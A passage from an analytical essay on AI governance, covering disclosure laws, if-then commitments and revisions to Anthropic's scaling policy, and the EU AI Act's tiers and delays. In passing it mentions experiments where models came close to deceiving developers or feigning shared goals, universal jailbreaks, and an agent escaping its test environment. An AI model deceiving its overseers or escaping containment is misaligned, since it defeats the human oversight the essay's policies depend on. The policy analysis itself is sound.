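They distinguish public disclosure from confidential reporting to an agency. Public disclosure lets academics and journalists help with the analysis, but a company can't publish its most sensitive findings. It can report those confidentially if the agency can keep them safe, which most states can't. So they regard state transparency laws as second-best and want federal reporting as well. Reporting would take companies little effort. A rule that the Biden administration proposed, since dropped, would have had about five companies send an email every few months. Once reporting is in place, they would add audits to check whether a company's plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

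The obvious libertarian objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list because of this risk, citing the federal government's use of such powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. They also argue that skilled staff and better information are hard to abuse, and that an ignorant government will probably regulate more harshly when it panics. This is persuasive for evaluators and whistleblower laws but less so for reporting duties, because an agency can gradually make those heavier.

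Their argument about money is weaker. They say they would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money spent on a measure in return for a 5% chance of improving the outcome. That reasoning would support almost any proposal that looks cheap, and it doesn't help decide which to fund first. The strategy also doesn't specify when a government should stop preparing and act. In a shorter version of the essay, Bullock (2026) admits that people may not agree on when that moment has come.

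### Whether models are the right target

The Internet Governance Project, a research group, criticized the March 2025 draft of the California report from the opposite direction. It argued that the harms the draft listed, such as malware, cloned voices and biased decisions, are old digital problems that frontier models did not create. It also argued that effective protection depends on the setting, so aviation regulators should write the rules for AI in flight control, and general rules on models would be ineffective. But it welcomed the draft's call to protect independent researchers.

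The review also rejected the idea that regulators can foresee what a technology will do. The draft had described a missed chance to secure the internet in the 1970s. The review replied that the internet as we know it did not exist then, and that officials who tried to secure it would mostly have guessed wrong and protected the telephone monopoly. It put the limit of useful anticipation at three or four years.

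The historical criticism is sound, but it counts more against detailed technical controls than against disclosure. A company can report what its model did last month without anyone predicting the next thirty years, and even three or four years is a long time in frontier AI. Disclosure still requires some foresight, because someone has to define a reportable incident, and SB 53's drafters did not foresee the attack that came.

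In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical, which undermines the claim that models add little to old dangers. The ability is in the model itself, and whoever controls the model can use it, so a regulator who looks only at applications will discover it late.

### What disclosure cannot stop

A company can comply fully with a disclosure law and still release a dangerous model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 yields only a "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety would require proven capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough", and argues that the state has no systematic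 way to check whether companies keep their word, so it must rely on journalists, tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Supporters can answer that publicity changes behaviour, because a careless company has something to lose if customers, insurers and rivals can compare safety practices. According to the California report, this could lead to a "race to the top", but only if outsiders verify what companies publish, which SB 53 does not require. The better answer is that disclosure was meant to be followed by further steps, so its success depends on whether legislators take the next one in time.

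Anthropic backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 because the risks were still too vague for precise rules, and legislators could use the disclosed information to decide what to regulate once the risks became clearer. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they had become clear, above all through what Mythos Preview could do to computer security, and that even the governments now taking action were at least a year behind. Anthropic released a proposal for compulsory outside testing along with his essay. Amodei runs a leading developer and may gain from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, but he moved from disclosure to stricter rules in the order that advocates of disclosure had described.

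It is less clear that disclosure laws caused the change. Amodei points to the model's abilities, which its own developer discovered, rather than anything a company filed under SB 53. The law also would not have prevented a worse outcome. Winter and Bullock observe that a developer could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and without breaking any law. SB 53 would have required a report only by the day of release, when attackers could already have been using the model.

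## The case for agreeing triggers in advance

A government that learns of a danger through disclosure still has to decide what to do about it. Supporters of if-then commitments want developers and governments to decide earlier, while the danger is hypothetical and no company has a finished product waiting. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place.

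Karnofsky calls a capability that triggers required safeguards a "tripwire capability". Developers whose models lack it have to do little beyond testing, so supporters can promise that the rule won't slow development before a danger is real. People can also support the rule whether they expect dangerous models next year or never. The first group can expect safeguards next year, and the second can expect the rule to require little more than testing.

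Only some dangers justify this much preparation. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, since a developer can simply adopt a cheap one as soon as the risk looks plausible. AI-assisted fraud probably fails the damage test because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. Karnofsky ended up with six candidates:

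- advising a non-expert on making a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for the effect it has
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software flaws
- automating or dramatically accelerating AI research itself

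### One commitment from start to finish

Karnofsky works through the first of these in detail. A usable rule needs a threshold, a test, a safety margin, a safeguard and an enforcer.

Setting the threshold requires specifying who is getting help and how much help they get. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model has the tripwire capability if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

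The ideal test would be an uplift study in which such people tried to make a real weapon. Since nobody can run that, researchers can set harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model, see where the advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. The simplest option is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. Answering them is far easier than guiding someone to a weapon, so a model that does badly is probably safe, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous.

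Karnofsky therefore also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. If the model passed, its developer should assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, because no harder test would be practical.

The safety margin allows for abilities that testers miss, which better prompting or further training might bring out. The developer acts when results suggest that the tripwire is near, before the model reaches it. In 2023, Anthropic set a sixfold buffer between the scale of its current model and the scale at which danger might begin. It dropped the number a year later because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer, as the changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains.

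If the tests show that a model is close to a trigger, the developer needs two safeguards. The first must reliably stop even determined users from getting weapons advice from the model. The second must make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's parameters, since anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse. A red team, a group of specialists, tests the first safeguard by trying to extract the advice, and approves it only if they can't. Security is harder to certify because one weak point can defeat all the other protections.

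A developer that can't provide both safeguards is not allowed to release the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development when it saw the warning signs. For an open-weight model, the rule could amount to a ban on release, and Karnofsky left open whether the protection would justify that.

Enforcement was the weakest part in 2024. Companies judged their own compliance, with some involvement from their boards and plans for outside audits. After the first year of its safety policy, Anthropic reported several lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic itself also assessed the risk from these lapses, and judged it to be minimal.

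Supporters never claimed that voluntary promises would be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the idea, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that such policies could create urgency about safeguards and make a pause more likely, but could not replace regulation. Karnofsky hoped that audits and formal standards would begin within a year or two, and that governments could then turn the commitments that worked into law. In the meantime, he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a rival without similar commitments was close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company has it, a single careless competitor can release them all from their commitments.

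### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Each company linked triggers to consequences differently.

OpenAI's original framework graded models from "low" to "critical" in four risk categories. The company could release a model only if the model scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below. This made the decision depend on how well OpenAI thought its safeguards worked. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined "critical capability levels" but let the company choose safeguards case by case, so outsiders could not know in advance what crossing a level would require. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

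Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to Karnofsky's framework. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Models started at ASL-2, and any that reached a named capability needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, expecting to fill them in once it better understood more capable models.

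### ASL-3 without proof

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, mainly to guard against people with modest resources using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also tightened security for the model's parameters.

In the post announcing version 3 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which it had not established that any model had crossed the threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

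This is a success for the safety margin, because Anthropic followed its rule as intended and accepted the drawbacks while the evidence was unclear. Anthropic also says the policy led it to build better classifiers, and some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons.

But Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that it could not make a strong case for binding others while it was uncertain itself. A regulator would have the same problem, because a developer with a release at stake would have a strong incentive to contest an unclear result.

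Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the month it took effect. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past all the safeguards, than from theft. The explanation is plausible, but a company that relaxes a requirement just as it has to meet it should expect people to doubt its reasons.

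### What version 3 dropped

The larger change came in February 2026 with Version 3 of Anthropic's policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did. Version 3 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

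Anthropic's three reasons were that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

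Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. The promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
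| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one company has weak safeguards, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but doesn't promise to.

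In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also sets public safety goals and grades its progress on them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks almost three months early. Such goals may keep staff working on safety, but missing one does not stop a release.

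Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended the change in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that its text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought the commitments were firmer. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one critic recalled Anthropic employees calling the policy an explicit commitment and saying that outsiders should hold the company to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had never trusted the policy and called it empty, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

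The policy did produce ASL-3, so "empty" goes too far. Karnofsky is right about the text, but in defending the policy he concedes much of the critics' point. A commitment that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome helps with planning but gives outsiders little protection. The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead.

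In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged that being honest about constraints is better on balance than keeping commitments a company won't follow. GovAI valued the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### The threshold for automated AI research

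Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. The concern is that AI will speed up the development of better AI until nobody can keep up with the risks. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had dramatically accelerated and automation was a likely cause.

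Anthropic uses "dramatic acceleration" to mean two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, counting both larger computers and better algorithms, then a year at double speed multiplies it by 81. Doubling the speed of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic clarified which it meant in April 2026 because its earlier wording allowed either reading.

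Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July. It decided that the threshold would not be met if automation greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This is because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. Anthropic admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Outside reviewers found the assessments hard to rely on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's first risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. The next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its November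 2026 review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, but said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold. Zinner explains that a forecast makes sense here because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time a benchmark shows it, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act too late.

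The announcement is evidence against the suspicion that a developer will always find a reason not to declare a threshold met. By then, however, declaring it required much less of Anthropic. Under the current policy, the company plans to log all critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people or models, attempt ambitious security research, and publish its findings for outside review. None of this requires a pause. The promises to delay apply only if Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold or will imminently develop one. The filing does not identify the future models it refers to or give dates for them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the promises now apply.

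### Staged release

A developer can apply the same idea to access by releasing a model to a few trusted users first and letting more people in as safeguards improve, rather than choosing between full release and none. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. The company gave the model to a few partners for defensive work in April 2026 and widened access in July.

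Staged release suits computer security especially well. A model that finds flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so giving defenders access first lets them repair some of their systems before attackers get the same help. The developer also learns from each stage and can stop before the next. Staged release would do less against biological weapons, because defences take longer to prepare, and it gives no protection if someone steals the model.

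The example is less encouraging for rules agreed in advance. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no capability threshold for hacking, although Karnofsky had put the rapid discovery of software flaws on his list in 2024. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz called it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threats, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. So in one of the clearest cases of a developer holding back a dangerous model in 2026, the developer's main safety policy had no trigger for the danger involved. The restraint depended on Anthropic's judgement, and another company with the same model could have judged differently. To make staged release a commitment, a developer would have to announce beforehand which capabilities require it and what must happen before each group of users gets access.

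### Reinterpreting thresholds

Some critics think people get used to each new capability and then decide it was not the dangerous one. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which developers would act on the rules they would probably have written several years ago. In 2020, for example, many people might have agreed to pause if an AI system deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done something close to this in experiments, and development has continued. These critics think a precaution should apply when a system looks potentially dangerous, whether or not it has definitely met the condition.

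Anthropic's history offers some support. Under its 2023 policy, a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently was a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic made this threshold a "checkpoint" that would prompt only further testing and faster preparation, because it no longer believed that the abilities it had described required ASL-3 safeguards.

Defenders reply that the early versions were meant to change. In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky called the work "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after another year or two. He added that companies could have waited years for thorough research before publishing anything, while the risks grew harder to prevent. On this view, the checkpoint is an example of learning, because Anthropic guessed in 2023 where the danger would begin and changed its mind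 when it understood the threat better.

The retroactive version also lets critics use hindsight, which the proposal was supposed to rule out. People in 2020 might have named many alarming milestones, including some that turned out to be harmless, such as holding a convincing conversation. A critic can now pick the ones that still look frightening.

Still, the defence would apply to almost any revision, including a self-serving one. Revisions are easier to trust when they come well before a model reaches the threshold and when someone outside the developer must approve them. Anthropic rewrote its requirements for the higher levels before it reached them, but it changed its definition of automated research a week before the date by which METR thinks it may have crossed that threshold. Anthropic publishes every change, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust,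 part of the company's own governance, but no regulator has to agree. Karnofsky himself wrote in 2024 that AI developers should ultimately face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves.

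## The case for scaling duties to risk

If-then commitments bind a few developers whose models approach a dangerous capability. They don't help a job applicant whom a hiring program rejects unfairly, because even a simple model can cause that harm. Supporters of a comprehensive law want one set of rules for both problems, with duties that increase with the possible harm and no new duties for most systems.

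The main argument for scaling duties to risk is that it limits the harm from regulatory mistakes. A legislature can't know in advance which uses of AI will prove harmful, and uniform rules would either burden a lot of harmless software or be too light for the dangerous uses. With tiers, a badly written rule for medical software doesn't affect spell checkers. A comprehensive law also covers uses such as recruitment, where no agency approves products the way regulators approve medical devices.

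Supporters would also introduce the duties in stages, so that companies have time to prepare and officials can learn from the early stages before the rest apply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites scholars who think clear rules and public trust would make companies more confident about innovating, and others who expect the duties to slow innovation.

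### The tiers of the EU AI Act

The main example is the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and has four risk tiers. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) illustrates them with everyday cases.

| Risk | Examples | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unacceptable | Certain forms of social scoring | The Act bans these systems |
| High | Recruitment, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight, robustness |
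| Limited | Chatbots, generators of synthetic images | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content |
| Minimal | Spell checkers, navigation | None specific to this tier |

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or law enforcement. It can also be a safety component of a product that needs an outside check under the product safety laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

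An exception covers systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task in a sensitive field. Software that sorts job applications into folders may qualify, for example, while software that ranks the applicants does not. The company that sells the system decides whether it qualifies. In 2025 the Commission proposed that companies no longer have to enter these exempted systems in an EU database. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept the requirement in a simpler form. This was sensible, because without the entry outsiders would have little chance of noticing that a company had put its product in the wrong tier.

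The tiers work less well for general-purpose models. One language model can correct spelling, answer customers, rank job applicants and score citizens, so it could belong in all four tiers at once. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that the Commission's first draft, from 2021, did not cover these models. Legislators added a separate chapter for them during the negotiations, as generative AI spread.

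### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Under that chapter, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the companies that build on it, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test those models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

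The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its impact is equivalent. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), training a model of this size then cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which matters because compute thresholds quickly become outdated.

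The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from developers, researchers and campaign groups. The final version appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer must decide beforehand how much risk it would accept, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds that level. The EU has therefore put something close to an if-then commitment inside a tiered law, although the developer still sets much of the threshold. Signing the Code is voluntary. Most leading American developers signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

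Many of the Code's demands concern how a company is run. Commitment 8, for example, requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- overseeing how the company manages the risk
- owning the risk
- supporting and monitoring the work
- providing assurance that it is done properly

The people responsible need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains what this commitment means and provides a checklist for putting it into practice. It came out fifteen months after the Code, which suggests that developers had been working with rather vague instructions. But a duty to put someone in charge of a risk will still make sense when today's tests are out of date.

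The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard, a type of European technical standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the matching law unless an authority shows otherwise. A developer can cite the Code as evidence of compliance, but it gets no such presumption.

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine developers only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

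### The missing standards

The high-risk duties depended much more on harmonised standards. The Act requires, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and a company needs to know what that means for its product. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had to spell this out.

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

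By July 2026, according to Danish Standards, the drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public consultation, and those on bias and data quality had not reached that stage. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the Act and gives it legal effect by listing it in the EU's Official Journal. In October 2026 a standard for quality management became the first to be listed, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. The others were still in development. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) criticised how openly the work was being done.

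National governments were also slow to appoint authorities to enforce the duties and bodies to check products. A company preparing for the original date of 2 August 2026 might therefore have had no standard to follow and no authority or checking body to consult.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act, would have tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other help, such as official guidelines. Once the Commission confirmed that enough was available, companies would have had six months to comply for the uses in Annex III and twelve months for the products in Annex I. If it never did, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I products.

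This dealt with the cause of the problem, but companies could not have known their deadline until the Commission announced it. Niestadt reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted to link the dates to the standards, while CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, wanted fixed dates.

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, using the two that the Commission had meant as a last resort. The duties therefore can't start early even if the standards are ready. This probably loses little, because the Annex III duties could have started sooner under the Commission's plan only if it had confirmed by the start of June 2027 that enough help was available. A further delay to the standards is a bigger worry, because the duties would then start without them, as they also would have under that plan.

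Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council agreed on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
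| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned practices in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties for new chatbots and generators | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of generated content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
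| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Two readings of the delay

Defenders of the Act can call this a proportionate adjustment. Legislators mainly postponed the duties that companies lacked the tools to meet, and left the rules for the most powerful models on schedule. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so an AI feature that only adds convenience does not count as high-risk if its failure could not endanger anyone.

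They made the law stricter in one respect. According to the law firm Cooley, a new ban covers AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or that generate child sexual abuse material. It applies both to systems built for this purpose and to those that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The ban started on 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, which had not included it. That is fast for EU legislation, and it shows that the same process can tighten rules when a harm becomes obvious.

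Critics object that in 2024 legislators set a start date for duties whose practical meaning depended on standards that did not yet exist, and assumed that committees would finish those standards on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, goes further and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes only give Brussels more time. If so, companies may face much the same problem in December 2027.

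Consumer and human rights groups had the opposite complaint. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay, which leaves people who apply for jobs or loans without the Act's high-risk protections for another sixteen months. The Commission had not prepared an impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature". That is a weak reason, because the amendments determine how long people go without protection.

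The delay will also have effects after 2027, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems on the market before the start date. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years. Most AI products change often, which limits the loophole, but the rule gives companies a reason to put off improvements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

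The critics' reading fits the high-risk duties better. Legislators postponed them because the instructions for complying were unfinished, not because they had learned that hiring software was safer than they thought. The EU was still right to pass the law before the standards were ready, since the standards bodies needed to know what it would require. But when it passed the Act in 2024, it could have made the start of these duties depend on the standards. The Commission suggested this only after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines.

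The chapter on general-purpose models has gone ahead without any harmonised standards. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested them, and it pointed developers to the Code instead. The drafters finished the Code in less than a year, though they too missed their deadline, by about ten weeks. The Code was probably quicker to write because it mostly tells developers to set up processes and justify their decisions, and leaves much of the measurement to them. Similarly, the first harmonised standard to be ready covers how a company manages quality, while the drafts on bias and data quality are among the furthest behind. A legislature that wants binding rules soon can start with the duties that need the least measurement, but it will learn less about whether the systems are safe.

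### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. The law requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label its output. The law also adds duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

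The EU and Colorado have both postponed duties under their AI laws. A grace period, during which the duties apply but companies aren't fined, has one clear advantage over postponement. Companies have to start complying, so officials can see which rules confuse them and correct the guidance before punishing anyone. When a government postpones the duties, most companies have little reason to try to comply, so it learns less. However, a company that expects no fine may also do very little, and a year without fines doesn't clarify an unclear rule.

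South Korea's grace period also matters little to large developers, because the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Small companies have more to gain from the extra time, since they are less likely to have lawyers who can tell them whether their product counts as high-impact.

The EU used the same method for general-purpose models, whose providers were bound by their duties for a year before the Commission could fine them. The method might also have worked for some of the duties for high-risk systems, such as keeping documentation. It would have been harder to justify for accuracy or robustness, because the law would have required companies to reach a level that nobody had defined.

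### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. They agree on a plan, the company gets advice on how the law applies, and the regulator sees the technology early. Under the EU AI Act, a company that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith won't be fined for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

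Each EU country must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than originally planned. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office open one for the whole EU, with priority for smaller companies.

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened the first one in 2016 and admitted companies in batches. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024) used these staggered entry dates to compare changes at companies that had joined with changes at companies that had not yet joined. Entry increased the capital a company raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50%. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. The paper found signs that the sandbox lowered regulatory costs and gave investors better information about the companies.

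Comparing early entrants with later ones is much better than comparing them with companies that never applied, which may have been weaker. The comparison could still be biased, because a company might apply just when it is ready to grow. Part of the benefit may also come from being selected. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, a sandbox that admitted everyone would help each company less.

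The result should apply best to small companies that make high-risk products, such as a start-up with a tool for assessing credit. Like the British companies, they need investors and face rules that are hard to interpret. But the study measured how well the companies did, not whether customers were safer or whether the regulator went on to write better rules. Those outcomes matter more for the timing of safety standards.

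It is even weaker evidence about frontier models, whose developers can already raise billions of dollars. A financial regulator can also limit the harm from a failed experiment by capping the number of customers and making the company compensate them. Those measures would not be enough for a model that could help a single user make a biological weapon, or for an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

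For ordinary high-risk systems, officials could still use a sandbox to learn where the rules are unclear before they have to enforce them. The EU's new timetable leaves little time for this, because a country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before the Annex III duties begin.

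## The case for approval before release

The EU AI Act lets a developer release even its most powerful model without official permission, and the AI Office checks compliance afterwards. Supporters of pre-release approval want the developer to show that a frontier model is safe enough, or at least give an authority the chance to block it, before the public can use it. An if-then commitment is more lenient, since it usually restricts the developer only once a model appears to be near a dangerous capability.

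### Three reasons to act before harm

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made the standard argument for regulating before a model has done serious harm. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They accepted that the models of 2023 did not seem able to threaten public safety severely, but they gave three reasons for acting before one could:

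1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Developers train a model on broad data and get broad abilities, some of which they did not plan and may not notice.
2. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it.
3. Models can spread quickly, and whoever obtains a copy may be able to get around the safeguards.

The first two reasons support testing and monitoring, which a government could require without controlling releases. The third is the strongest reason for a check before release, because nobody can take back copies already in circulation. It applies fully to open-weight models. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so for closed models the argument depends more on how much harm could happen before anyone noticed and on the risk that someone steals the model.

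Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to cover models that could have dangerous capabilities, since testing has to begin before anyone knows whether they do. They suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of compute, and admitted that their definition was not yet precise enough for a law.

Their system had three parts. A standard-setting process would determine what developers must do and update the requirements quickly. Registration and reporting would let regulators see what developers were building. Enforcement could begin with voluntary certification, but they doubted this would be enough. A government could instead give an authority power to punish violations, or require a licence to release a frontier model and perhaps even to develop one.

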